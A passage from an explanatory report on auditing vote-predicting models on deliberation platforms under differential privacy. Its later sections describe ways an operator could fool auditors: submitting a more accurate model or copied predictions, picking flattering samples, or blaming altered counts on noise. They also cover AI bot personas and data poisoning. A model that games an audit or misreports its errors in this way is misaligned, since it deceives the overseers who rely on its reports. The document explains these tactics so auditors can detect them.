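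The opposite approach is to keep the original text but train the model under differential privacy, which also reduces accuracy. Cyffers reports that language models trained with an ε of 2 are about five years behind ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, a private model with an ε of 8 scored 39.2 percent when the best ordinary model scored around 90 percent. An auditor who tested a privately trained copy would learn little about the errors of the model the platform uses.

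It is usually better to leave the written answers where they are and publish only noisy counts based on them. For example, a program could count the wrong predictions among participants who mentioned a disability, and the custodian would deduct the query from the privacy budget as usual. Auditors who need to see why an answer led to a wrong prediction could still read some originals in a secure research environment, but the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy would not cover that access.

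### How large should epsilon be?

Suppose an attacker knows what the model predicted for a participant and thinks the prediction is equally likely to be right or wrong. After seeing the noisy count of errors, the attacker can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>) certain of either, where ε is the privacy budget.

| ε | Greatest certainty the attacker can reach | Noise on the error rate of the subgroup of 60 |
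|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 24 points |
| 0.35 | 59% | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 73% | 2.4 points |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.3 points |

In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose that the organisation start from the risk it can tolerate and work back to ε. In their example, the organisation decides that taking part may at most double the odds that someone correctly infers something about a participant from the published result. They prove that, for any kind of statistic, these odds can change by a factor of at most *e*<sup>2ε</sup>. Doubling therefore allows an ε of half the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.35. For a single count of errors, the odds change by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so the protection is stronger than the organisation requires. At this ε, noise and sampling error in the subgroup of 60 would together be about 9 points, so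 a gap of 15 points would be suggestive but not convincing.

Researchers usually recommend an ε below 1, as Pathiraja and Reiter note, but organisations often use higher values. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists 2.64 for Google's daily reports on movement during the pandemic and 17.14 for a file from the 2020 US census. At 17.14, the formula allows one person's data to make a result up to 28 million times as likely. The paper argues that the theory no longer supports claims of privacy at such values, and that organisations may use the term "differential privacy" to suggest a guarantee they don't provide.

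Others consider this too strict, because the definition assumes an attacker who knows almost everything else in the data. Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, think this assumption probably overestimates the threat in practice. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites evidence that even an ε of 7 or more can protect adequately against existing attacks, although in theory an attacker could then succeed more than 99 percent of the time. That evidence comes from attacks that try to tell whether someone's record was in a model's training data, which is harder than subtracting two totals about car owners. In a village or a small office, an attacker may well know how most of the others voted. The strict view therefore suits small groups on a deliberation platform better than it suits a model trained on millions of records.

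Values of ε from other projects are also a poor guide, because a budget means little without its scope. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that lists of such values have nevertheless been the main help available to people choosing their own. According to the catalogue on the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, Google's Environmental Insights Explorer uses an ε of 2 per user per week, which by simple addition comes to 104 for someone in the data all year. According to Cyffers, Apple's first system advertised a budget of 1 but allowed 16 per day, so within a few days the total was too large to guarantee much privacy. A custodian that gave every yearly audit of the same votes a new budget would make the same mistake, though the total would grow more slowly.

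Cyffers doesn't regard such cases as a reason to give up on differential privacy. The risk is hard to judge under any method, and rival methods often hide this difficulty by giving no number for the risk. The minimum group size of ten, for example, seems easier to explain than ε, but it doesn't protect against the subtraction that exposed the woman on Mill Lane.

For an audit with one or two important subgroups of about 60 people, a total epsilon of 1 per person is a reasonable starting point, provided that it covers all of a participant's answers and every audit for as long as the records exist. The custodian could tell participants, "If someone thinks you were equally likely to vote for or against the car ban, including your answers in the audit could make them at most 73 percent sure how you voted, apart from anything they could guess from how people like you voted."

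## Do privacy protections make auditors miss real errors?

The few studies that have measured the effect of adding noise to totals found that it rarely hid a difference between two large groups. Other protections did more damage, such as giving the auditor a small sample, replacing real records with artificial ones, or leaving out rarely shared items. None of these studies used votes from a deliberation platform. Their data come from parole and health insurance records, job advertising, income surveys and Facebook, so some findings apply to predicted votes better than others.

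### Two simulated audits

Zaccour and colleagues trained two models on real records, audited the models, and then degraded the data in five ways to see which conclusions changed. One model predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York state had public health insurance. The team trained each model on 70 percent of the records and used the other 30 percent to compare its predictions for two racial groups. The real gaps between the groups were fairly small, so the team also created versions of the data with large gaps by changing people's group labels.

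They simulated three levels of access, each of which has a counterpart on a deliberation platform.

| What the auditor receives | Counterpart on a deliberation platform |
|---|---|
| Four counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | The table that a remote query returns |
| Individual records, with the model's predictions or a way to query the model | Participants' rows and predictions in a research data centre |
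| Individual records and a description of the model, but no predictions | A public file of votes, which an outsider uses to train a copy of the model |

The five kinds of damage were noise in the counts, fewer records, missing features (the facts about a person that a model uses), values missing more often for one group, and synthetic data.

Adding noise did the least harm. With 1,000 records, auditors could still draw the right conclusion at an ε of about 0.5, and with more than 5,000, at 0.05. Auditors can add more noise to larger samples because the noise doesn't grow with the size of the group. At an ε of 0.05, for example, the noise in one count is about 28 people, which is 1.1 percentage points in a group of 2,500 but 47 points in a group of 60.

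An audit could reach the right conclusion and still estimate the gap inaccurately. When the gap was large, the sample was 1,000 records and ε was 1, only 20 percent of the insurance estimates and 52 percent of the parole estimates fell within the full audit's margin of error. But most of this inaccuracy came from the small sample. Without any noise, 20 percent of estimates from samples of about 2,000 insurance records and 50 percent from samples of about 1,550 parole records fell within that margin.

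Small samples can make a model look biased against the wrong group. In one parole test with a true gap of 7 points, the gap was reversed in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 records and 25 percent of samples of 500. This happens when a sample includes, by chance, unusually many people from one group whom the model labels risky. However, the usual formula for sampling error predicts reversals in only about 1 percent of samples of 1,000 and 5 percent of samples of 500. The team also resampled each sample, which adds variation but probably explains only part of the difference.

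Auditors with small samples can combine their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines several auditors testing one language model and finds that adding up their counts for each group gives the same answer one auditor would get from all the data. But the auditors can't verify one another's counts. The usual safeguard, ignoring results far from the majority, would also throw out results from auditors who had reached unusual groups.

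### Large groups and a group of 60

Zaccour and colleagues compared two large groups. A random sample of 1,000 parole records contains about 575 Black and 425 white people, so even their small samples had several hundred people in each group. An auditor of a deliberation platform may be looking for errors in a much smaller group.

Suppose again that a model is wrong about 20 percent of participants overall and 35 percent of a subgroup of 60 people. The auditor has named the subgroup in advance and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

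| What the auditor receives | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| The exact number of errors | 83% |
| The number with noise, ε = 1 | 80% |
| The number with noise, ε = 0.5 | 68% |
| The number with noise, ε = 0.05 | 8% |
| Exact figures from a random fifth of the records | 21% |

If the group had 1,500 members, the auditor would detect the same gap more than 99 percent of the time in all five cases. An ε of 0.05 therefore works for comparing the two halves of a consultation, but it makes an audit of the subgroup of 60 little better than guessing. Giving the auditor a random fifth of the records makes the subgroup's gap much harder to detect than moderate noise does, because it leaves only about 12 of the 60 people.

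### Records with gaps

Missing features cause errors when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. With less information about each person, the model tends to give everyone similar predictions, so a large gap between groups looks smaller than it is. Estimates became unreliable after the team removed only two or three of the least important features from the insurance data, or five to seven from the parole data. An auditor may not notice the problem, because operators often don't disclose which features their model uses.

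This problem doesn't arise if the operator supplies its original predictions. An auditor of a deliberation platform should therefore compare real votes with those predictions rather than rerun the model on records from which the operator has removed ages or written answers.

Missing data can also mislead auditors when it affects one group more than another. When Zaccour and colleagues deleted 1 percent of the values of the five most important features, and only for the disadvantaged group, an average of 72 percent of estimates stayed within the full audit's margin of error. For auditors who had to train their own copy of the model, the figure was 25 percent. Deleting more values made fair models look biased and slightly reduced the apparent bias of unfair ones. On a deliberation platform, older participants might be more likely to withhold their written answers from an audit. An auditor who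 then reran the model would give it less information about them than it had during the consultation, so it might make new errors.

Training a copy also takes more data, because the auditor has to use most of the records to train it. For the parole model, the auditor needed about 2.6 times as many records to get estimates close to those of the full audit.

The findings about noise and sample size should apply well to predicted votes, since both models made yes-or-no predictions that the team could check against real outcomes. The findings about how many features an operator can safely remove apply less well, because these models used a table of personal facts, while a vote matrix is mostly empty. The insurance results are closer to an audit of subgroup error than the parole results, because they compare error rates. The parole results compare how often the model predicted reoffending in each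 group, and predicted votes can differ between groups because their opinions do.

### When artificial people replace real ones

Synthetic data are artificial records generated to resemble a real dataset. Operators like them because an auditor can examine individual rows that don't belong to real people. Zaccour and colleagues tested four programs that generate such data, and all four made real gaps in how two groups were treated look smaller. With PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally however large the real gap was. When the gap was large, almost none of the estimates from any program fell within the full audit's margin of error.

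A likely reason is that these programs reproduce the strongest patterns in the data and lose weaker ones. To preserve a gap in error rates, a program has to reproduce how a person's group, real answer and predicted answer are related. In the earlier example about banning cars from Main Street, 80 percent of voters supported the ban, but only 40 percent of those aged 65 and over did. A program that learned the overall figure but not the difference by age would invent older participants who mostly supported the ban. The model had predicted "agree" for most older people, so its predictions would look accurate for these invented participants.

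*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for synthetic data. In this scheme, the auditor tells the platform which group they want to examine and how many records they need. The platform runs its model on its own data and releases one protected dataset containing the real outcomes and the predictions. The auditor can then analyse this dataset as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

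The team tested three ways of protecting the data. One randomly changes some of the values in each record, like the phones that sometimes send a false vote. The other two, MST and AIM, generate synthetic records. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using 32,561 records from the 1994 US census in one test and 378,816 newer census records in another. The audit compared the models' results for men and women. At an ε of 10, all three methods gave estimates close to the true gap, even from fairly small samples. The two synthetic methods were also accurate on two other measures of fairness.

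The main comparison was with an auditor who knows nothing about the platform's users and tests the model on invented people with random characteristics. That auditor is easy to outperform, because a larger sample of unrealistic people still gives the wrong answer. In a separate experiment with more realistic substitutes, the team trained a model on people in California, where the true gap between men and women was 1 percentage point, and audited it with people from other states. The estimates were off by an average of 13 points. For the same reason, an auditor can't replace a consultation's participants with respondents to a national opinion poll.

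Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set MST and AIM to preserve the relationships between the protected group, the real outcome and the prediction, which is probably why these two programs succeeded where the others failed. This works for a group that the auditor has named in advance, but doesn't guarantee accurate results for one discovered later. If the auditor needs only the named group, noisy counts would provide the same information more simply.

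An ε of 10 also gives very weak protection. The method that changes values at random would leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged about 99.995 percent of the time, according to the formula in *P2NIA*. Accuracy fell when the team lowered ε to strengthen protection, and the two synthetic methods became unstable at intermediate values of ε on the larger dataset. The study therefore doesn't show that synthetic data can protect political opinions strongly and still reveal errors about a small group.

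### How many more people an auditor needs

An auditor can make up for noise by testing more people. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) calculates how many more are needed for the kind of job-advertising audit described earlier, in which a platform returns noisy counts of its relevance scores for each group. The auditor recruits people who are qualified for a job and checks whether each score is equally likely in every group, a standard called equality of opportunity.

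The required number of people *n* in the smallest group is

without noise: *n* ≥ (2/α²) × ln(2*k*/δ)

with noise: *n* ≥ (8/α²) × ln(3*k*/δ)

Here α is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, δ is the permitted risk of error, and *k* is the number of groups multiplied by the number of possible scores. With two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerated gap of 20 points and a 5 percent risk of error, the auditor needs about 450 people per group without noise and 1,880 with it. Noise typically multiplies the number of people needed by about four, and never by more than 6.34.

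The factor of four arises because the proof cautiously allots half of the total error to sampling and half to noise, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many people. In practice, the noise is often much smaller than the half allotted to it. With 450 people and an ε of 1, it adds only about 0.3 percentage points of error to a group's share, so an auditor may need hardly any extra people.

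The guarantee still depends on having enough people in every group. To check for a 15-point gap between two groups in how often predictions are right, the formulas require about 450 people per group without noise and about 1,950 with noise. A social media company can easily find another 1,500 people per group, but a consultation in which only 60 participants were over the age of 80 can't. The earlier calculation found that an auditor may well detect a 15-point gap for those 60 people, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

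Imana and colleagues also assume that the auditor samples randomly within each group, that ε is more than half of α, and that the platform runs its real algorithm and reports the results honestly. They had not tested the method on a working platform. The closest equivalent for a deliberation platform would be to compare how often the model predicts "agree" in each group when participants actually agree. The formulas apply to that comparison, but other measures could need a different number of people.

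### What researchers missed in Facebook's data

The Facebook URLs dataset shows what can go wrong when researchers depend on protected data for years. Facebook released it in 2020 through Social Science One, a partnership with academics. The original version gives monthly counts of people who viewed, clicked on or shared each of about 38 million web links. The counts are divided by country, age and gender, and in the United States also by estimated political leaning. Researchers used the dataset to compare political groups, much as an auditor would use noisy totals, although it doesn't contain predicted votes.

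Facebook protected the data by adding noise to the counts and leaving out links that few people had shared publicly. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), a link was included if its number of public shares, plus a little noise, was above 100.

#### Correcting for the noise

Noise with an average of zero doesn't bias a simple total, but it can bias a comparison between variables. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that it can make a relationship look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its direction. For example, an auditor might ask whether a model makes fewer errors in groups that cast more votes, using noisy figures for the number of votes. In a simple regression,

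measured effect = true effect × *V* / (*V* + *N*)

where *V* is the variance of the true figures and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of the variation the auditor sees is noise, and the measured effect is half the true one.

The organisation that adds the noise can publish the noise's variance, which lets an analyst reverse this calculation. Evans and King adapted established methods for correcting measurement error to the Facebook data, and their project page links to free software for this. The corrected estimates are valid but less precise. In the example, doubling the measured effect also doubles its standard error, so a weak relationship may remain undetectable.

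The Facebook dataset used in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) was enormous, but dividing it by link, month, age, gender and politics left many counts too small to stand out from the noise. The researchers selected their news sites from the 1 percent of websites with the most views, partly because noise would have obscured activity on the rest. Those 2,629 sites accounted for more than 77 percent of views. On a deliberation platform, the same approach would limit the audit to popular statements and large groups.

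#### The links that were left out

The cutoff at 100 shares distorted some results much more than the noise did. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with a representative panel of internet users whose web visits the company Nielsen had recorded. The table shows where people went when they clicked links on Facebook in December 2018.

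| Type of website | Panel, all links | Facebook dataset | Panel, only links also in the Facebook dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 52% | 55% |

The Facebook dataset overstated the share of clicks on fake news by a factor of four. When Allen and colleagues limited the panel to links that were also in the Facebook dataset, the panel produced most of the same error. The dataset included 84 percent of the panel's fake news links but only 23 percent of its links to non-news sites, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly.

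A cutoff can also create false trends. According to *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, activity in 46 countries followed almost the same path over several years, probably because changes to Facebook's feed altered how many links reached 100 shares. An apparent surge at the start of the pandemic was largely the end of a trend that had begun in mid-2019.

A deliberation platform could cause a similar error by publishing predictions only for statements with at least 100 votes. Those statements might be older or more appealing than the ones left out, and models often have less information about statements with few votes. An auditor could then conclude that the model was accurate without testing the statements on which it was most likely to fail. Allen and colleagues recommend dropping the cutoff and relying on noise instead. Where a link itself could reveal something private, they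 suggest hiding the full address but still naming the website.

#### The users who were left out

In September 2021, researchers learned that the dataset they had been using for about two years was missing about half of Facebook's US users. It included only people who had interacted with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem by comparing the dataset with Facebook's August report on widely viewed content. Facebook blamed a technical error and told researchers that data from other countries were accurate, Engadget reported.

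Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, for The Independent, that some researchers said they had lost months of work. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a note to their published study saying it covered only the half of US users with a political score. Other work was less affected. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their comparison in an addendum, and fake news fell from 10 to 7 percent of clicks in the dataset. That was still nearly three times the panel's figure, so their main conclusion held. It also matched the panel's figure of 7 percent after links were removed, which strengthened the case that the cutoff had caused the distortion.

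None of these accounts cites the noise as a reason the mistake went unnoticed for so long. Someone with a reliable total for comparison could still detect the loss of half the users if the noise averaged zero. But Fraxanet and colleagues note that the dataset doesn't include the number of people it covers. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* also discourages comparing it with other datasets, because differences in coverage can make the comparison invalid. That advice is sound for estimating an exact number of shares, but a comparison with another dataset revealed the missing users.

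A deliberation platform could easily make the same mistake. Polis leaves most people who cast fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups, so a file organised by group might unintentionally omit them. The auditor can check by asking how many participants have no group and comparing the total with the organisers' announced turnout. The auditor should do this before measuring error rates, because a rate calculated correctly for half the participants can still be wrong for the full set.

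### How analysts read noisy figures

People who misunderstand the noise can misread even complete, well-protected data. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) gave 15 experienced data analysts two versions of Wikipedia's view counts for each page by country. One version rounded every daily count up to the next 100. The other used differential privacy, with noise that stayed within about 36 views in 95 percent of cases. The documentation explained both methods.

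Fourteen of the 15 could give the margin of error for a single day's figure, which they could find in the documentation. The next task was to average a page's views over ten days and give the margin of error for that average. Only three knew that the margin for the differentially private version shrinks by a factor of √10, from about 36 views to 11, because noise above and below the true value partly cancels out. Several others thought the errors would add up and make the average less certain.

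They may have been thinking of the total. Over ten days, the margin for the total grows to about 113 views, but the total is ten times as large, so the margin is smaller relative to the total. With the rounded figures, the margin for the average doesn't shrink, because rounding up always shifts figures in the same direction.

An auditor who thinks that combining noisy figures adds uncertainty could dismiss a real problem. Suppose a custodian publishes noisy error rates for older participants in ten districts, and each is slightly higher than the rate for everyone else. No single district's result is convincing, but the ten combined may be. The opposite mistake is to treat the difference between two noisy figures as exact, when its noise is about 1.4 times as large as the noise in each figure.

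Triedman and colleagues recommend tools that calculate margins of error automatically. For an audit, the custodian could provide the margin for each group and for each comparison that readers are likely to make, such as older against younger participants. The study was small and its data were not about political opinions. Its participants analysed data regularly, so journalists or councillors reading an audit would probably find the task harder.

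Many participants found rounding easier to understand at first but came to prefer the differentially private figures once they had to calculate with them. Some then assumed that the more useful version must protect privacy less, which doesn't follow. The participants' experience supports Allen and colleagues' recommendation to replace cutoffs with noise, because an analyst can correct for noise of a known size but can't recover what a cutoff has removed.

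Researchers disagree more about whether noisy totals are enough. Imana and colleagues would give auditors only the totals. Zaccour and colleagues object that totals can show a model treats groups differently without showing why. The evidence favours individual records for checking small groups and finding unexpected errors. But individual records would not have solved the problem at Facebook, where the dataset included only half of the US users.

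## Can an auditor still detect manipulation when individual responses are hidden?

An auditor who sees only protected totals can still detect large-scale manipulation, but will usually miss a few fake participants or an operator that hands over only favorable records. The best evidence of manipulation is in individual rows, exact voting times and complete totals, and privacy protections remove much of it. Records that the operator and participants create before the audit can replace some of this evidence.

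### What each kind of manipulation leaves behind

| Manipulation | Traces | Protections that remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or coordinated participants | Bursts of votes, impossibly fast answers, near-identical rows | Leaving out voting times, splitting rows into batches, releasing only totals, adding noise |
| A flattering sample of records | Group sizes or approval rates that differ from those in the full data | Withholding the full data, hiding small groups, adding noise |
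| Altered predictions or a swapped model | Predictions that don't add up to the published figures, a changed model fingerprint | Keeping the model and its predictions secret, adding noise |

Leaving exact voting times out of a public file makes participants harder to identify, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing if 200 accounts voted in the same minute.

Gelauff excluded two of 271 Polis conversations over vote integrity. Gelauff doesn't say what looked wrong with them, and the number excluded doesn't show how common manipulation is, because careful manipulation would go unnoticed. But the public files contain every vote and its time, so Gelauff could suspect a problem without the operator's help. Noisy approval rates would have given little reason for suspicion. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, similarly writes in *Gaming Polis* that many ways of gaming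 the platform would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". The page doesn't list these methods, to avoid helping attackers.

Honest participants can leave the same traces as manipulators. Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who votes on a phone and again on a laptop gets two similar rows. In the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, 26 percent of more than two million votes arrived in the first 24 hours, which a successful launch could explain. The Computational Democracy Project also points out that a large turnout from one opinion camp isn't gaming. Short rows often match by chance, and a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session. Matches between long rows are better evidence, because two people with an even chance of agreeing on each statement would match on all 30 shared statements only about once in a billion times, although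 political allies will match more often.

Chappell writes in *What the bot?* that AI bots posed as participants in the consultation for Perth 2050, a report on the future of the Australian city. The article comes from Scitech, one of the two organisations behind the report. Near-identical rows may also become a weaker clue. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, AI personas can now imitate real users convincingly instead of copying and pasting, and defenders should look for statistically unlikely consensus. On a deliberation platform, that might be several hundred accounts that differ on minor statements but agree about the car ban more uniformly than any real group would. An auditor who sees only totals could detect a group that large, but not a group of ten.

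### Why noise hides ten fake participants

Differential privacy sets a limit on detection that no statistical test can beat. Take any test that raises an alarm when the published results look manipulated, and suppose it raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when everyone is honest. Now replace one honest participant with a planted one. The privacy guarantee says that one person's data can make any result at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely, and an alarm is one such result. Replacing a second person multiplies the chance by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> again. After *k* replacements,

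chance of an alarm ≤ *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup> × false-alarm rate

With ten planted participants and an ε of 0.1, the multiplier is *e*<sup>1</sup>, or 2.72, so the chance of an alarm is at most 13.6 percent. The auditor would miss them at least 86 percent of the time.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give the limit for one person, in a paper about protecting the 2020 US census. They also give a second limit, which matters when the first would exceed 100 percent. For *k* people it becomes

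chance of an alarm ≤ 1 − *e*<sup>−*k*ε</sup> × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The table shows the lower of the two limits, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Planted participants | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 36.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 95.3% | over 99.9% |

The paper's table gives 0.820 for one person at an ε of 0.5, which is a misprint for 0.082.

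The limit stops constraining detection when *k* × ε reaches about 3, as with 30 planted participants at an ε of 0.1 or three at an ε of 1. Beyond that point, detection is possible but not guaranteed. Kifer and colleagues note that only a system that uses its whole privacy budget to expose one person's data would come close to the higher figures.

An auditor who knows exactly what to count can reach the limit. Suppose no honest participant answers 30 statements in under 30 seconds, and the custodian publishes a noisy count of accounts that did. At an ε of 0.1, the noise alone exceeds 23 in 5 percent of cases, so an auditor who accepts that rate of false alarms raises the alarm only when the count is above 23. Ten fast fake accounts would push the count past that threshold 13.6 percent of the time. At an ε of 1, the threshold falls to 2.3 and the auditor would almost certainly catch them. But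 an auditor who splits a total ε of 1 evenly among ten checks has only 0.1 for each, and the fake accounts may show up in only one of them.

Counting near-identical rows requires even more noise, because one person's row can closely match many others and so change the count by much more than 1.

The same guarantee protects small honest groups. If ten residents of a care home all oppose the traffic plan, noise stops readers from learning that from the results. Ten fake accounts that all oppose the plan get the same protection, because the guarantee depends on how many accounts' data change, not on whether real people hold them. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016) points out that this protection is noticeable only for small groups and small values of ε. A custodian who lowers ε to protect families and small offices therefore also allows more fake accounts to go undetected.

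Small groups of fakes also have little influence on noisy results. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that when a model is trained under differential privacy, the same factor of *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup> limits what an attacker can gain by planting *k* records. The ten fakes that an auditor can't detect at an ε of 0.1 therefore can't greatly change the odds of any particular audit result. This limit doesn't apply to the platform's own figures if they are reported without noise. In a subgroup of 60 with 24 supporters of the car ban, ten planted supporters would raise reported approval from 40 to 49 percent.

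### When participants' phones add the noise

If participants' own devices randomise their answers, a few attackers can distort the totals far more than they could by lying in an ordinary survey. At an ε of 1, 100 people who agree send about 73 "agree" messages, and 100 people who disagree send about 27. The auditor therefore has to treat a difference of 46 messages as a difference of 100 people, which means counting each message as about 2.2 people. At an ε of 0.1, the difference is only about five messages, so each one counts as about 20 people.

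An attacker can change the app so that it skips the coin toss and always sends the answer the attacker wants. In a consultation of 3,000 people with an ε of 0.1, 100 attackers could move a total by about 1,000 people. About half of their phones would have sent that answer anyway, so the attack adds about 50 messages, each of which counts as about 20 people. Without the noise that phones add, the same 100 attackers could move the total by only 100. The noise itself typically moves the total by about 550. An outsider can use this attack to raise a proposal's approval, but only someone who knows what the model predicted for each attacker, as the operator does, can use it to lower the measured error rate.

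Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that coin tosses share this weakness with every method in which each device sends one randomised message without further exchanges. With any such method, *m* attackers among *n* participants can shift an average by roughly *m*/(ε*n*), compared with *m*/*n* for ordinary lying. This is because strong privacy makes each message almost independent of the person's answer, so the auditor has to infer large differences of opinion from small differences in the messages, and an attacker needs to produce only the small differences. Cheu and colleagues also show that the auditor can't tell the manipulated messages from those of honest people who hold different opinions.

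Questions with more options are more vulnerable. When estimating how answers divide among *d* options, attackers can increase the distortion by a further factor of about √*d*, so a question that asks people to pick one priority from 100 is roughly ten times as easy to distort as these figures suggest. Cheu and colleagues recommend either checking that each device runs the real randomising software, for example through attestation, or using cryptography to add noise to the combined total instead. Either approach would limit attackers to giving false answers, which checking the software cannot prevent.

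### An operator that chooses its own sample

An operator that chooses which records to provide can mislead an auditor using only real ones. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a dishonest company could mislead an auditor. It measures fairness by disparate impact, the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and regulators often require at least 0.8.

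The team treated cheating as an optimisation problem. The company looks for the mix of records that reaches the required ratio while staying as close as possible to its real data, then draws a sample from that mix. Some versions of the attack pick certain real people more often, or replace some people with similar ones from the same data. Others alter people's characteristics or outcomes. The company can draw many samples and submit one that passes.

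A supervisor with the full data then ran seven statistical tests at 95 percent confidence. Most compared the sample's overall distribution with the real data's, using three measures of distance, and one compared only the predictions. The table shows the highest ratio any attack reached without failing a test. The first row uses samples of 500 and 1,000 people from 5,000 records, and the others use 2,000 and 4,000 from 20,000.

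| Data | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, older census | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income, newer census | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health cover | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests prevented the company from reaching 0.8 in four of the seven cases. Altered records were the easiest to detect. In three datasets, tests based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reacts strongly to records that don't exist in the original data, rejected every sample that contained them. Samples of real people were harder to detect, especially when the true ratio was already close to 0.8 or when few records had to change. Only about 1 percent of the bank records involved fraud, so a few substitutions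 were enough to make a very unequal model look perfectly fair.

Errors in a small subgroup are rare in the same sense. Suppose an operator gives the auditor a fifth of the records, including 12 of the 60 people for whom the model made 21 errors. About one random sample in eight would contain two errors or fewer among those 12 people, so the error rate would appear to be at most 17 percent instead of 35. The operator could draw random samples until it got one of these, which would take about eight attempts, and no test of the sample itself could show that it had discarded the others. If the auditor received half the records, including 30 of the 60 people, a sample with an error rate that low (five errors or fewer) would occur only about once in 330 attempts.

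Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a larger sample is the most effective defence, and that auditors should not let the company choose the sample. Their tests also need the full data for comparison. On a deliberation platform the custodian would have to run them, because an auditor who could see all the data would not need a sample. Written answers are also harder to test because software has to turn them into numbers before it can compare distributions. Lafargue and colleagues suggest using a language model for this but tested the idea only on images.

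### Altered predictions and convenient noise

An operator can also give the auditor better predictions than the ones it used. It might run a more accurate model for the audit, or copy the real votes into the prediction file and add a few mistakes. Lafargue and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

An auditor can detect a swapped model by comparing totals. Suppose the consultation report lists 1,860 of 3,000 participants as supporting the car ban, but the predictions and votes in the audit add up to 1,795. If the noise is typically 1.4 people, the gap of 65 is clear evidence that the audited data differ from the data behind the report. If the auditor has split the privacy budget over 50 queries and the noise is typically 71 people, noise alone could explain the gap. A researcher also compared totals with an outside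 source to discover that Facebook had omitted half of its US users from a dataset.

Predictions copied from real votes may be implausibly accurate. In the test that Peng and colleagues cite, people matched their own earlier answers only about 82 percent of the time. A model that correctly predicts 98 percent of new answers on divisive statements deserves suspicion, although people probably answer more consistently within one session. Auditors can still check for this under most privacy protections because they need only the overall error rate.

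A dishonest operator can also use noise as an excuse. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes an organisation that changes a result, or leaves out voters whose preferences it knows, and blames the difference on the noise. An operator that adds the noise itself could report 12 errors instead of 21 in the subgroup of 60, so that the subgroup's error rate appears to match the average. Honest noise would lower the count by at least nine about one time in five at an ε of 0.1, but only about once in 16,000 at an ε of 1. The operator can't publish the noise to prove it was honest, because subtracting it would reveal the exact count. *Trust but Verify* (2021), which is about transport companies sharing data with cities, illustrates the same problem with a dishonest vote count.

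In Biswas and Cormode's solution, the operator and auditor create the noise together. The operator tosses a long series of secret coins, publishes a commitment to each result, and proves that every commitment contains a 0 or a 1. The operator and auditor then toss a public coin for each secret one, and a head reverses the secret result. The noise is the number of 1s in the final series. The operator can't control it because the public coins are tossed after the commitments are published, and the auditor can't subtract it because the secret results stay hidden. The commitments can be added together without opening them, so the auditor can check that the published total equals the committed data plus this noise.

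The method can lose a lot of accuracy in a small group. By the paper's formula, an ε of 1 with a δ of one in 100,000 requires 1,221 coins, which add noise with a standard deviation of 17 errors, or 29 percentage points in the subgroup of 60. The Laplace noise used earlier had a standard deviation of 1.4 errors. The formula is conservative, so fewer coins would probably be enough. The proof also doesn't show whether the committed data were true.

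### Commitments and receipts

Many forms of manipulation fail if the operator has to lock its records before it knows what the auditor will test. The operator can do this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each vote, called a commitment. This doesn't expose anyone's vote as long as each commitment includes its own secret random number. Without that number, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of "agree", "disagree" and "pass" and see which one matched.

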